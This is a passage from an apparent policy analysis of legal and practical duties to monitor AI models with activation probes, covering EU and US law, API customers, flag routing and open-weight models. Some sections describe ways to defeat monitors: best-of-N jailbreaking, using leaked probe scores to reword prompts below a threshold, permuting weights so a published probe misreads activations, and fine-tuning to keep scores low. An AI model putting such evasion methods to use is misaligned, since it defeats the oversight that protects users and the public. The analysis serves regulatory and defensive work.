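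In *Scarlet v SABAM* (2011), the Court of Justice of the EU held that EU law did not allow a national court to order Scarlet, an internet provider, to filter its customers' traffic for copyright infringement. The filter would have examined all communications of all customers, as a preventive measure, for an unlimited time and entirely at Scarlet's expense. The court found that the order would seriously infringe Scarlet's freedom to conduct a business, because Scarlet would have to install "a complicated, costly, permanent computer system". It also found that the order failed to respect users' rights to data protection and to receive and share information. Cheap internal monitoring would weaken the first objection, but would not by itself answer the second.

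| Objection in *Scarlet* | Effect of a cheap probe |
|---|---|
| The system is costly and complicated | Weaker, at least for large providers |
| It is permanent, and the company pays for it | A smaller burden, but the duty is still permanent |
| It analyses everyone's communications | None |
| It identifies users who send unlawful content | None, although a monitor can block an answer without recording who asked |
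| It may block lawful communications | None, since this depends on the false positive rate |

A regulator could still hope for a different outcome with a probe for weapons requests. The court was weighing users' rights against copyright, which it stressed is not absolute and must be balanced against other rights. Preventing mass deaths matters more than preventing music piracy, so the case for requiring the probe would be stronger. The court also worried that a filter couldn't tell lawful sharing from unlawful, partly because copyright exceptions differ between countries. Instructions for making a nerve agent are easier to classify, although the evidence on chemists and security engineers shows that telling legitimate requests from harmful ones would still be a problem.

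### The European ban on general monitoring duties

In *Scarlet*, the Court of Justice of the EU relied both on balancing and on a flat prohibition, then in the E-Commerce Directive, against requiring internet intermediaries to monitor everything they transmit or store. In *SABAM v Netlog* (2012), it rejected a similar filter for a social network that stored its users' files. The prohibition is now in Article 8 of the Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's law on online intermediaries. As *Art 8 DSA No general monitoring or active fact-finding obligations* (2025) quotes it, governments may impose "no general obligation to monitor the information" that these services transmit or store.

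The accompanying recital, reproduced in Hannes Snellman's *Recitals DSA 30*, allows monitoring "in a specific case". A probe that looks only for weapons requests could still count as general monitoring. SABAM's filter also looked only for certain works, and it was general because it had to examine everything to find them. In 2019, the court allowed an order requiring Facebook to remove posts equivalent to one already found defamatory, provided that Facebook did not have to judge each post for itself. Using a probe means judging requests that nobody has seen before, so that exception would be hard to use.

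The recital also says that the ban applies to duties that are general "de facto", so requiring a result instead of a technique may not avoid the ban. For example, a company could hardly catch 90% of weapons requests without scanning everything. A court could therefore treat a rule requiring that catch rate as a general monitoring duty, even if the rule doesn't mention scanning.

The ban may not cover AI services at all, because it protects only "intermediary services", which carry or store information that other people provide. A chatbot receives a prompt from its user but writes the answer itself. Bassini and Palumbo argue in Verfassungsblog's *Beyond Intermediaries* (2026) that this makes generative AI a poor fit for the category. The law protects intermediaries because they don't exercise editorial control, and a company whose system creates the content looks more like a publisher.

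In *Between search and platform*, Lorente and Gardhouse (2026) take the opposing view that ChatGPT is a hosting service, one kind of intermediary, because it stores the prompts users write and the custom versions of ChatGPT they build. They argue that people who use a service that depends on stored input implicitly ask it to store that input. This explains why the ban might cover prompts, but it gives weaker support for treating ChatGPT's own answers as information provided by a user.

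On August 31, 2026, the European Commission designated ChatGPT a very large online search engine under the DSA. According to Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, the designation rests on ChatGPT's search function, and the status of ordinary chat is still open. The law defines a search engine as "an intermediary service", as the law firm Pinsent Masons notes in *ChatGPT designated as 'very large online search engine' in the EU*, so OpenAI can argue that Article 8 now protects at least the search function.

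From January 2027, the designation requires OpenAI to assess the systemic risks of the service and take "reasonable, proportionate and effective" measures against them. It could choose a probe as one of those measures, but if Article 8 applies, the authorities can't order OpenAI to scan everything. A model sold through an API with no search function is less likely to have this protection, so a regulator might be freer to require monitoring of that model than of ChatGPT.

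A drafter could reduce the legal risk by applying the duty to the model's answers, treating a dangerous answer as a defect in the company's own product. But this would still involve monitoring prompts to some extent, because the activations computed while the model writes an answer also reflect the prompt. The EU could also pass a law creating an exception to Article 8, which is ordinary legislation. Such a law couldn't override the rights to privacy and free expression in the EU's Charter, so the objections about users would remain.

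### When a required scan becomes a government search

In the United States, the main obstacle is the Fourth Amendment, which protects people against unreasonable government searches. It doesn't restrict a private company that searches its own service for its own reasons. But if the government compels the search, a court may treat the company as the government's agent and each scan as a warrantless search.

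The Supreme Court applied this reasoning in *Skinner v. Railway Labor Executives' Association* (1989), which concerned federal rules on drug and alcohol testing of railway workers. The court held that the Fourth Amendment applied even though private railways did the testing. It applied even to tests that the rules merely allowed, because the government had strongly encouraged them and wanted to share the results. The court then upheld the testing as reasonable because impaired workers could cause serious accidents. Whether a monitoring law survives could likewise depend on how serious the danger is and how much the monitoring intrudes on users' privacy. A court would also have to decide whether users reasonably expect privacy when they talk to a chatbot.

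Congress avoided the problem in its law on child sexual abuse material, which requires online services to report such material when they become aware of it but explicitly doesn't require them to look for it. Many companies scan for it anyway, and courts have generally treated those scans as private searches, so prosecutors can use what the companies find.

A compulsory scan could make that evidence inadmissible. Suppose the law required the example service to run a probe and send confirmed cases to the police. A defendant could argue that the company had searched the conversation on the government's orders, and a court that agreed might exclude the conversation from the trial. The state might then convict fewer people than if it had left monitoring voluntary.

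The argument is weaker against a law that requires a company only to block dangerous answers and publish statistics, because the government then learns nothing about individual users. But compulsory blocking raises a free-speech problem under the First Amendment, because some of the blocked answers will be lawful. To defend such a law, the government would need evidence of how rarely the monitor blocks legitimate questions, such as a chemist's, and the monitor's low price would do little to help its case.

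## Dividing the duty between API providers and their business customers

A monitoring law also has to specify who must comply. This is harder when one business builds its product on another's model, because the API provider can read the model's activations but its business customer knows more about the users.

Suppose a clinic and a school use the same model through an API, and someone asks it how many painkillers would be dangerous. The question is routine from a nurse using the clinic's app, but it might be a sign of crisis from a pupil using the school's homework tutor. The provider can see a little of this difference, because customers usually send standing instructions with each message, and an instruction such as "you are helping nurses" changes the model's activations. But any customer can write that instruction, and only the clinic can check that its users are nurses.

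Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026), in *Regulating AI Agents*, call this a "many-hands problem", in which several parties share control and knowledge and none sees the whole risk. They argue that the AI Act relies on downstream businesses to manage risks using information from the model's developer, an approach that fails if the information comes late or lacks detail.

### One message, step by step

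| Step | Who controls it | What that party can check | What it can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| A user writes a message in an app | Customer | The text, the account and the user's history | Refuse the message or show a crisis line |
| The app adds instructions and documents and sends everything to the API | Customer | All the text it sends | Remove sensitive material; attach a user identifier |
| The model processes the text and writes an answer | API provider | Activations and text | Stop the answer, record a score or restrict the customer's account |
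| The answer returns to the app | Customer | The answer, plus any flag the provider attaches | Replace the answer or alert staff |
| The app carries out an action the model proposed, such as a payment | Usually the customer | The action and its target | Refuse it or ask a person to approve it |

A probe runs at the third step, and its flag can go to the provider's software, the provider's staff, or back to the customer. The software can stop the answer immediately. The staff can suspend an account, but suspending the clinic's account would cut off every nurse, unless the clinic sends an identifier for each user.

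The provider also can't contact someone it doesn't know. In ChatGPT, which OpenAI runs itself, automated systems and trained reviewers look for signs of acute distress in teenagers, and OpenAI may notify parents who have linked their accounts. If the same teenager writes to an AI tutor built on OpenAI's API, OpenAI has no linked parent to notify, though the tutor company or the school might have a parent's contact details.

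### Why the provider's duty is the most feasible

API providers are few, they control the software that would run the probe, and each can cover all its customers with one monitor. Suppose the example service's 10 million daily exchanges come from 1,000 business customers with 10,000 exchanges each. If the provider spends $95,000 a year on red-teaming, that is $95 per customer. If every customer had to build and red-team its own monitor, the red-teaming alone would cost $95 million a year, nearly as much as the service spends on computing.

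Gardhouse and colleagues similarly argue on efficiency grounds that changes to the model prevent prohibited content more reliably than overlapping safeguards in every product built on it. But a law that simply requires providers to "monitor all traffic" would be unclear about some important uses of their models.

### Customers with zero data retention

Some business customers have zero data retention agreements, under which the provider doesn't store their prompts or answers after processing a request. The provider can still monitor the model's activations, because a probe works while the model is answering and needs no stored text. Under these agreements, Anthropic still keeps the results of its safety classifiers. OpenAI also has automated safety systems for such customers, but its *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) explains that until recently those systems checked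 each interaction separately.

The provider loses the ability to compare conversations. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* gives the example of best-of-N jailbreaking, in which an attacker sends hundreds of slightly different versions of a prompt, hoping one will work. If each version has a 1% chance of getting past the monitor, 300 attempts give the attacker a 95% chance of at least one success. Stored monitor scores would expose this attack even without the text of the prompts, because one account would have triggered nearly 300 flags. They would be much less useful against a spying campaign that uses harmless-looking requests from many accounts.

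In June 2026, Anthropic began requiring 30-day data retention for its most capable models, even for customers with zero retention agreements. Many customers, especially in regulated industries, found this hard to accept. Anthropic and OpenAI have since developed systems that compare conversations while the customer controls the stored data or its encryption keys.

There is therefore no technical reason for a monitoring law to exempt customers with zero retention. The law could require the provider to score their traffic and keep the scores. Keeping the conversations is more intrusive, so the regulator should have to justify that requirement separately.

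### Models sold through cloud companies

Businesses can also use a model through a cloud company such as Amazon or Google. According to Anthropic's *API and data retention*, Anthropic processes customers' data on some of these platforms, but Amazon processes it on its Bedrock service and Google processes it on the version it manages. Anthropic requires 30-day data retention for its most capable models on every platform, but on Bedrock and Google's Agent Platform the data stays with the cloud company.

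Placing the whole monitoring duty on one company may not work, because the model's developer may not hold the records, and the company running the servers may have no probe for a model it didn't train. A drafter could instead require whoever runs the servers to monitor, and require the developer to supply a tested probe, its threshold and any updates.

Resale can make the chain longer. A hospital might buy software from a vendor that uses Claude through Amazon Bedrock, which puts Amazon and the vendor between Anthropic and the hospital. A flag that stops at the vendor doesn't help the hospital, and the vendor may not be allowed to see what a doctor wrote. The contracts along the chain have to specify who receives flags and who acts on them.

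### Fine-tuned versions

Some providers let customers fine-tune a model, which means training it further on their own examples. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) concludes that fine-tuning removes safety controls inside a model, while controls on the surrounding platform can persist. A probe shares features of both kinds of control. The customer can't delete it, because the provider still runs the fine-tuned model, but fine-tuning changes the activations that the probe reads. In Shire and Kim's experiments, one model update raised a probe's false positive rate from about 1% to 15%. A customer's fine-tuning could have a similar effect.

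The provider would therefore have to retest the probe on every fine-tuned version. A test with 7,000 prompts of 1,000 tokens each uses 7 million tokens, about a minute of the example service's traffic. But if customers made 10,000 versions a year, testing each once would use as many tokens as a week of traffic, or about 2% of the year's total, and could cost more than the monitor itself.

A regulator could reduce this burden by requiring a full test only if the probe's scores have shifted on a few hundred harmless prompts. A model fine-tuned to evade the probe might pass that quick check, so the provider should also inspect the training data. OpenAI's fine-tuning jobs aren't eligible for zero data retention, so the company can keep the data it would need to inspect.

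### The provider's own use

API providers also use their own models, often with fewer restrictions. Kwon and Casper (2026) note in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* that AI companies often use "helpful-only" versions internally, which comply with any request. These models may also be able to read private code or start training runs. Monitoring them is technically simple because the company controls every part of the system. But no customer or outside researcher sees what happens, so regulators depend heavily on what the company tells them.

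Existing laws only partly cover internal use. The AI Act's rules for general-purpose models refer to placing a model on the market, which developers don't do with internal models. However, a recital treats a model as on the market once its developer builds it into a system and puts that system into service, including for the developer's own use. Kwon and Casper think this covers most internal models doing operational work.

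California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act mention internal use and require large developers to send regulators confidential quarterly summaries of their risk assessments. The summaries don't have to include the underlying data. Developers must also review their assessments before using a model "extensively" inside the company, but neither law defines the word. A company that gradually gives an experimental model more work might never reach a point where the review is clearly required.

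Extending a monitoring duty to internal use would raise a practical problem, because safety staff write harmful prompts as part of their jobs. Red-teamers made about 198,000 attempts against Anthropic's cascade, and a monitor that reported them all would mostly report the company's own tests. But exempting tests entirely would be a mistake, since OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face during a test. A rule could exempt registered tests from probes that detect harmful requests but still require the company to monitor the model's actions, such as the commands it runs and the network connections it opens.

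### What customers can reasonably do

Customers can check text and actions. The text classifiers discussed earlier would add between 8.7% and 20% to the cost of answering. Checks on actions can be much cheaper. For example, a bank's software could refuse any transfer above $1,000 to a new account until an employee approves it. That rule works even if an attacker has manipulated the model and evaded the provider's probe.

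A customer can also follow the provider's instructions, as Article 26(5) will require of deployers of high-risk systems. The provider needs to explain in those instructions what its monitor does and doesn't cover. If a probe is built to detect only weapons requests and cyberattacks, a school should know that the probe isn't checking for bullying or self-harm.

It is also reasonable to expect a customer to name someone to receive flags, respond within a set time and suspend a user or feature when necessary. But suspension can also cause harm. For example, a clinic that relies on a model to summarise patients' notes needs another way to do that work before switching the model off.

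The 2026 amendments to the AI Act give some customers a right to the provider's help. According to Gardhouse and colleagues, if a customer changes an AI system's purpose so that it becomes high-risk, the customer takes on the provider's obligations and the original provider has to cooperate. The original provider must share technical documents and known failure modes, and give targeted access for testing. But it can avoid this duty by clearly stating that customers must not adapt the system for high-risk uses. The duty covers help with compliance, so it doesn't clearly include live monitoring flags.

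### Regulating downstream developers directly

Lawmakers disagree about how much to demand from these businesses. *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (Williams, Schuett and Anderljung, 2025) covers companies and individuals who modify someone else's model, including by fine-tuning it or connecting it to tools. Such changes can make a model more capable or weaken its safeguards, sometimes by accident. The original developer can't foresee every modification. If the law binds only that developer, a regulator may be unable to intervene directly when the developer's safeguards fail. The developer may also respond by forbidding useful modifications.

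However, the many downstream developers range from individuals to large corporations. A single set of rules would suit few of them, and the cost would fall hardest on small firms. Many developers also lack the model access they need to find and fix the risks they create. Gardhouse and colleagues warn that software companies in the United States have sometimes made users responsible for risks that those users had little practical control over.

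Williams and colleagues recommend relying on voluntary guidance and requirements on the original developers, and imposing targeted duties on downstream developers only where they can still raise the risk to an unacceptable level. This is sensible for modified models, but their analysis leaves out businesses that use a model unchanged. The main reason to impose a duty on those businesses is that they know their users. A companion chatbot can put a distressed teenager at risk even if its operator has never changed the model.

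Monitoring duties should depend more on how the model is used than on the company's size or how much it modifies the model. A regulator could ask all business customers to name a contact and be able to suspend use, but require active monitoring only for sensitive uses such as companionship or medical advice. A small company that summarises meeting notes would then have almost no duties, unlike a company of the same size that offers an AI companion.

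### Passing flags to customers

Anthropic and OpenAI already offer to send some flags to business customers. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* describes a system that can keep activity data in the customer's cloud account, encrypted with the customer's keys. Anthropic's software analyses a rolling window of traffic for signs of serious misuse, such as stolen credentials or attempts to develop offensive cyber or biological capabilities. The flags go directly to the customer, whose staff review them.

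OpenAI's Private Safety Processing sends full alerts to the customer, while OpenAI receives only each alert's category and severity. OpenAI says it needs context over time to detect some risks but doesn't need access to sensitive customer data (Axios, *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs*, 2026).

Confidentiality is an objection to some ways of passing on flags, but it was also a reason for creating these systems. Many of Anthropic's customers handle legal advice, inside information or drug-safety reports that only certain people may see. The customers' own reviewers are already cleared to read this material, so sending them the flag exposes less than having Anthropic's staff read the conversation. The person who wrote the message may still object, because a flag can lead an employer to examine a message it would otherwise not have read.

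The customer could also be misusing the model. If a criminal group sets up a company and buys access, a flag sent only to that company warns the criminals. OpenAI's design partly addresses this, since OpenAI can act on the category and severity of a flag without reading the text. A law requiring providers to pass flags on to customers should let providers keep at least the category and severity.

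False alarms would be a burden for small customers. In the earlier calculation with 1,000 harmful exchanges a day, the example service had about 5,900 flags, of which 5,000 were wrong. If these were spread evenly over 1,000 customers, each would get about six flags a day, five of them wrong, and would need half an hour a day to review them. In practice, a security company would get far more flags than a bakery. Anthropic doesn't charge for its system, but customers have to staff the alert queue themselves, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud*.

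Flags could also help attackers, especially if they came with exact scores. Suppose a probe blocks anything above 0.6 and an attacker's prompt scores 0.92. The attacker tries twenty rewordings, keeps the one with the lowest score, 0.85, and repeats this until a version falls below 0.6. If the provider reveals only whether it flagged each prompt, all twenty rewordings get the same result and the attacker learns much less. A daily alert with no score reveals less still. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI mentions sending customers a probe's score in these announcements.

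These objections matter more for some harms than for others. When someone asks for help with a weapon, the provider can block the answer itself, so the customer needs only a delayed alert that identifies the account. A suicidal user usually isn't trying to evade the monitor, and the app has to respond immediately, so the flag should arrive with the answer. Anthropic's and OpenAI's systems look designed for the weapons case. Neither company lists suicidal statements among its examples, and a flag raised by comparing conversations over time could come too late to help a suicidal user.

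A regulator could require providers to pass on alerts they already generate, which would add little cost. Requiring them to create a new probe for suicidal statements would be a larger demand. The probe would cost almost nothing to run, but the provider would have to collect examples, agree on a definition with clinicians and test the probe on every model it sells.

### A 20-person company with a companion chatbot

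A company with 20 employees might run a companion chatbot on someone else's API. If it has 5,000 daily users who each have 20 exchanges a day, its traffic is a hundredth of the example service's. At the same cost per exchange, it spends about $1 million a year on the API. If 0.05% of exchanges contain signs of suicidal thoughts, it has to respond to 50 a day.

| | The company's own text classifier | The provider's probe |
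|---|---|---|
| Yearly computing, at the earlier rates | $87,000 to $200,000 | About $12,000, including a text classifier for flagged cases |
| Who sets the threshold | The company | The provider, unless it lets customers choose |
| Examples from real users | The company already has them | The company has to share them with the provider |
| After a model update | The classifier is unaffected, though the bot's answers may change | The provider has to retest the probe |
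| Who has the legal duty to respond | The company | The company |

The probe looks much cheaper, but the company can use it only if the provider offers it. The text classifier could also cost less than the rates in the table, because those rates come from systems built to resist people seeking weapons. OpenAI has long offered a free moderation service that scores any text a customer sends, including for signs of self-harm, and OpenAI keeps none of that text. With such a service, the company's main costs would be connecting it to the app and testing it.

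It is unclear which option would be more accurate. In McKenzie and colleagues' tests, the best language model beat the best probe at a strict threshold, but probes improved overall when given labelled examples from the setting where they would be used. The companion company has those examples but not the activations. To supply examples, it would have to send the provider some of its users' most private conversations or pay clinicians to write realistic substitutes.

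The company also knows things that would help it set the threshold. For example, if its chatbot offers horror stories, a general probe may react to every fictional death. With a false positive rate of 1%, an average user would get a mistaken crisis notice every five days and might start to ignore the notices. At 0.1%, the user would get one every 50 days. If a monitor with the 0.1% rate missed 10% of suicidal statements, it would catch 45 a day, miss five and send about 100 mistaken notices.

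If the company could also get a flag from the provider, it would do best to use both. If the probe had the same error rates and the two monitors made mistakes independently, both would miss the same statement only 1% of the time, which is one missed statement every two days instead of five a day. Mistaken notices would double to about 200. Real monitors would probably miss some of the same statements, such as when a user describes a plan as a friend's, so the improvement would be smaller.

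The company would keep its legal duty under California's SB 243 even if it used the provider's probe, so an injured user could still sue the company if the probe failed. The company might recover some of its losses from the provider, but only if their contract allowed it. OpenAI also makes customers who opt out of its normal content retention responsible for any moderation and reporting the law requires.

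A business that relies on an API provider's probe would want the contract to state the probe's tested error rates and promise notice before any change. Otherwise, a model update might make the probe less accurate without the business noticing. A business with 20 employees has little power to negotiate such terms with a large AI company, so a regulator could make them the default.

Receiving flags creates a legal risk of its own for the business customer. If the provider sends a flag at 3 a.m., nobody reads it until 9, and the user dies in the meantime, the family's lawyer could show that the business had a warning and did nothing. The app should therefore display the crisis line without waiting for an employee to read the flag.

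Providers may hesitate to offer a self-harm flag because they could be sued over every statement the probe misses. A law could protect providers that publish accurate error rates from liability for individual misses. More of them might then offer the flag, but a family harmed by a missed statement might be able to sue only the business customer, which could be too small to pay damages.

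## Applying the duty to open-weight models

An API provider's customers can't switch off its probe, because the probe runs on the provider's servers. Whoever runs an open-weight model also controls the software around it and can leave the probe out. A low price doesn't prevent this, because a fraudster has reason to remove even a monitor that costs only 1% of the computing bill if it might stop the fraud.

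The law can still apply to the developer that publishes the weights, the host that sells access to them and, in some cases, the organisation that runs them on its own equipment. What each can reasonably do depends partly on how well a probe works once it is outside its developer's control.

### Why a published probe is easy to break

A developer could publish a probe along with the weights. The file would be tiny, since a linear probe for vectors of 4,096 entries is only 4,097 numbers. But those numbers fit only one layer of one model. The software can't compute the score for a model whose vectors have a different length, and even a model with vectors of the same length may hold the same information in different entries.

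In the lock-picking example, the probe's weights were (2, −1, 1) and the prompt scored 0.69. Suppose another model computes the same vectors with the first two entries swapped. The vector for "locks" becomes (0.1, 1.2, 0.7), and its product with the weights falls from 3.0 to −0.3. The whole prompt then scores 0.48, so a monitor with a threshold of 0.6 lets it through.

Someone who has the weights can make this change deliberately. Reordering the entries in the same way throughout a model leaves its answers unchanged but makes the published probe read the wrong numbers. Serving software that could not start without the probe would therefore offer little protection, even if nobody could remove the check.

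Fine-tuning can cause similar damage by accident, as model updates did in Shire and Kim's experiments. They tested updates that developers had released, so the effect could be larger or smaller when a hospital fine-tunes a model on its own records. Anyone with both the weights and the probe can also deliberately train the model to answer harmful requests while keeping the probe's score low.

### Which controls survive

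Ansari sorts twenty ways of governing models in use into three groups: six are for monitoring, seven for verification and seven for enforcement. They range from counting the tokens in each request to filtering answers and suspending customers. Each has a readiness rating.

| Rating | Meaning | Number of mechanisms |
|---|---|---|
| Currently deployable | A major provider already has the underlying technology in commercial use | 15 |
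| Near-term | The technology exists but needs two to three years of integration or scaling up | 2 |
| Requires R&D | Key parts are missing, and may take five to ten years | 2 |
| Speculative | The idea exists, but nobody has put it into production | 1 |

The rating "currently deployable" means only that a commercial basis for the mechanism exists, judged mainly from documentation by Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Amazon. A mechanism can have this rating even if it is too unreliable for a regulator or cannot withstand an attack.

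A second rater independently scored seven of the twenty mechanisms, chosen at random. The two raters agreed on five, and the second rater scored the other two one step more cautiously. Their weighted agreement, which counts larger disagreements more heavily, was 0.74 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. Counting all disagreements equally lowers it to 0.53. Seven mechanisms are too few to show much more than that another person can apply the scoring scale.

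One disagreement was about monitoring a model's reasoning, which for Ansari includes activation monitoring. Ansari calls activation monitoring "research-stage" because none of the four vendors offers it to customers through an API. But Google and OpenAI already run probes on their own services, so the label is more accurate about what customers can buy than about what providers can do.

Ansari also rates thirteen of the twenty mechanisms as adequate against a user with few resources, but none as adequate against a state that runs a model on its own servers. Whether a mechanism works against someone who fine-tunes the model depends on where it is implemented. Fine-tuning can remove refusals that a developer has trained into the weights. A permission check in the serving software can survive, unless the same person also controls that software. A separate text classifier or an account suspension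 survives unless the person controls the whole platform. The underlying evidence concerns trained-in refusals, and Ansari doesn't test probes.

A host can still read the text, retest the probe and close the account if a customer fine-tunes a model on the host's servers, but it loses all of these controls if the customer downloads the model and runs it at home. This is a good reason to place the continuing duty to monitor on whoever runs the servers, and to give the developer duties that it can complete at release.

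### What a developer can publish

A developer can train and test a probe once for everyone who uses the model. The release would need to include more than the probe to be useful to a host.

| What the developer releases | What a host can do with it |
|---|---|
| The probe, with the exact model version and layer it reads | Attach it in the right place |
| The threshold and the error rates measured at that threshold | Predict how many flags to expect, or choose a different threshold |
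| Harmless test prompts | Reset the threshold after fine-tuning |
| Harmful test prompts, given only to vetted hosts | Check how many attacks the probe now misses |

Sharing this work could save hosts a lot of computing. Alfano and colleagues trained their probe on 2.1 billion tokens. A host that trained a probe on that much text for each of 200 models of similar size would process 420 billion tokens, about 42 days of the example service's traffic. If developers supplied the probes, the host would only have to test them. At 7 million tokens per test, all 200 tests would take as much computing as about three and a half hours of traffic.

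The drawback is that attackers get the probe too. They can try thousands of wordings in private, then send the lowest-scoring one to a host that uses the same probe. The host can respond by retraining the probe on extra data or by adding a text classifier that it keeps secret. The developer could instead give the probe only to hosts, but a file held by hundreds of companies is unlikely to stay secret for long.

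A probe that runs by default has some value even if users can delete it, because many people never change defaults. Ansari rates all seven enforcement mechanisms as adequate against a deployer with few resources. A default probe would mostly protect careless organisations from misuse by their own users, and would do little against an organisation that intends harm.

Outsiders can also build such tools, because they have the weights. *Under the Hood of a Reasoning Model* describes two sparse autoencoders that Goodfire, a company that studies models' internals, trained on the 671-billion-parameter model DeepSeek R1 and published. A sparse autoencoder converts a model's activations into a longer list of features, most of them zero at any moment, that are easier to match to recognisable concepts. Goodfire's autoencoders don't detect misuse, but they show that outsiders can do this kind of work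 without the developer's help. If a foreign developer ignored a duty to publish probes, a regulator could pay someone else to make them.

### The AI Act's open-source exemption

The AI Act exempts developers of some open-source models from some duties, but the exemption makes little difference to monitoring. Under Article 53(2), developers need not write technical documentation for the AI Office or for companies that build on their model if they publish the weights and information about the model's architecture and use, under a licence that lets anyone use, change and share the model. Article 55 applies only to models with systemic risk, which the exemption doesn't cover, so their developers must meet it whether or not the weights are open.

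Article 2(12) contains a separate exemption for open-source AI systems, but it doesn't cover high-risk systems, prohibited uses or systems with transparency duties, such as chatbots. So a hospital can't avoid the monitoring duty in Article 26(5) by choosing an open-source system for a high-risk use.

The exemption for models removes developers' duty to tell the companies that build on a model about its capabilities and limits, which is information that would have helped hosts. A legislature would have to narrow the exemption to make developers publish probes and error rates for smaller open-weight models.

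For models with systemic risk, the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* requires safety mitigations that take into account "the model's release and distribution strategy". Measure 5.1 also requires these mitigations to withstand pressures such as fine-tuning attacks. A developer that publishes weights could therefore hardly rely on a probe that runs only on its own API, or on a published probe that anyone can delete. It would have to either build lasting mitigations into the weights or delay the release.

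Two of the measure's examples fit open-weight models well. "Offering tools for other actors to use" would cover publishing a probe, and staging access would cover keeping the weights private at first. If the remaining risk is unacceptable, Measure 4.2 requires the signatory not to proceed until it has reduced the risk. That measure also lists withdrawing or recalling a model, which a company can do with a model served through an API but not with weights that people have already downloaded.

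*Mitigating Cyber Risk in the Age of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025), written before the Code was final, found significant gaps in how the Act and the Code deal with open-weight models. The final Code addresses the developer's decision to release a model, but its commitments don't bind the hosts and users who run the model afterwards.

### Giving hosts the same duty as API providers

A host can do almost everything an API provider can. Even if it didn't train the model, it has the activations, can stop an answer and knows who is paying. For example, according to Ansari, Google's cloud platform runs its own classifier for suspected child sexual abuse material on images sent to Anthropic's models, separately from Anthropic's filters.

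The main difference is that a host may offer hundreds of models, many with few users, and its customers may add fine-tuned versions. A regulator could limit the work by requiring monitors only for models above a capability threshold. This would also keep the cost of monitoring low relative to the cost of running the model, because capable models are usually expensive to run. A host could not offer a model above the threshold until a tested monitor existed for it.

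Probes are harder to run on the largest models, because hosts have to split these models across several worker processes and Khatri's free library doesn't run that way by default. Until the software improves, some hosts may find it easier to monitor the model's text instead. A duty that sets error rates would let them use either method, but a duty to run probes would be hardest to meet for the largest models, which matter most.

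The duty can't easily extend to companies that rent out bare machines. Their customers install the model and control the software, so the company could read the activations only by inspecting everything on the rented machine. For monitoring purposes, those customers are self-hosting users.

### Organisations that run their own models

An organisation that runs a model itself can monitor it more closely than an API customer can. A hospital could choose which layer to probe, label conversations without sending them to another company and set a threshold for its own staff. Those labels would be useful, since McKenzie and colleagues' probes improved with only a few hundred examples from the setting where the probes would be used.

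In the best documented case of a company using probes to protect its own service, the Japanese internet company Rakuten wanted to remove names, addresses, phone numbers and email addresses from messages to its AI agents before processing them further. Goodfire's *Deploying Interpretability to Production with Rakuten* describes the system the two companies built in 2025. Real messages were too sensitive to use for training, so they trained the probes on synthetic messages and tested them on real ones in English and Japanese.

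The probes read a middle layer of a "sidecar", the small open-weight model Llama 3.1 8B, rather than the model that answers Rakuten's users. Both models process the same messages in parallel. When the researchers asked Llama to find the personal data, it scored 51% on F1, a measure that combines missed items and false alarms. A probe that read Llama's activations scored 96%. The probe cost about a tenth as much as GPT-5 Mini and a five-hundredth as much as Claude Opus 4.1 for the same task, with comparable accuracy.

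Goodfire, which produced these figures, also found that an even smaller text classifier, trained specifically for this task, matched the best probe when the researchers required exact matches and beat it when they accepted partial ones. Goodfire argues for the probe because a company can add new categories without retraining the sidecar or affecting the existing probes.

A sidecar needs only text, so an API customer could use one too. Its activations also stay the same when the company replaces its main model, which keeps probes from failing after an update. But the company has to run a second model. An 8-billion-parameter sidecar adds about 10% to the computing if the main model uses 80 billion parameters for each token, and doubles it if the two models are the same size. A sidecar also can't show what is happening inside the main model, although Oldfield and colleagues found that using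 the main model's internal information improved detection only slightly in their tests.

Rakuten had its own reasons to find personal data, and a bank or hospital would have similar reasons to detect leaks and dangerous advice. Regulators already inspect many such organisations, so they could check for monitoring during those inspections. A criminal group has no reason to monitor itself, and a regulator would first have to find it. Extending the duty to hobbyists would be worse, because regulators would have to search private computers for a monitoring file that the owner could reinstall just before the visit.

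### How far open-weight models trail

How much a regulator loses by leaving private users unmonitored depends on what their models can do. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) looked for the first day on which a publicly available closed model had matched each leading open-weight model's score on an index of general ability. On December 3, 2026, the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, was 93 days behind. The best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. The true gaps may be larger, because AI companies may have reached those scores earlier with unreleased models.

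The gap has been wider for hacking. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, published in October for the research group Epoch AI, estimated it at six to seven months based on GLM-5.3, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), put the gap at four to seven months in July, compared with six to ten through most of 2025.

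Both estimates predate the release of Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights in November. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that the open-weight model matched a closed model from June on three simulated networks built for testing attacks. Neither model completed AISI's hardest network. Together, these estimates suggest that for roughly three to seven months, a monitor on a new closed model guards abilities that misusers can't get from a downloaded model.

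### Will misusers simply switch models?

If API providers have to monitor and private users don't, people with harmful plans can move to an open-weight model. In June, when open-weight models were catching up with Anthropic's Mythos, Uren (2026) made a version of this objection in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*. A monitoring duty might then inconvenience chemists and security engineers without stopping the people it targets.

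Open-weight models are already useful to attackers. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive hacking and dual-use biology tasks in a test by the nonprofit SaferAI. In *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap*, Lee (2026) used GLM-5.3 to study Firefox security fixes that were public but had not yet reached users. The model turned them into working attacks on six releases, for roughly $1,000 each.

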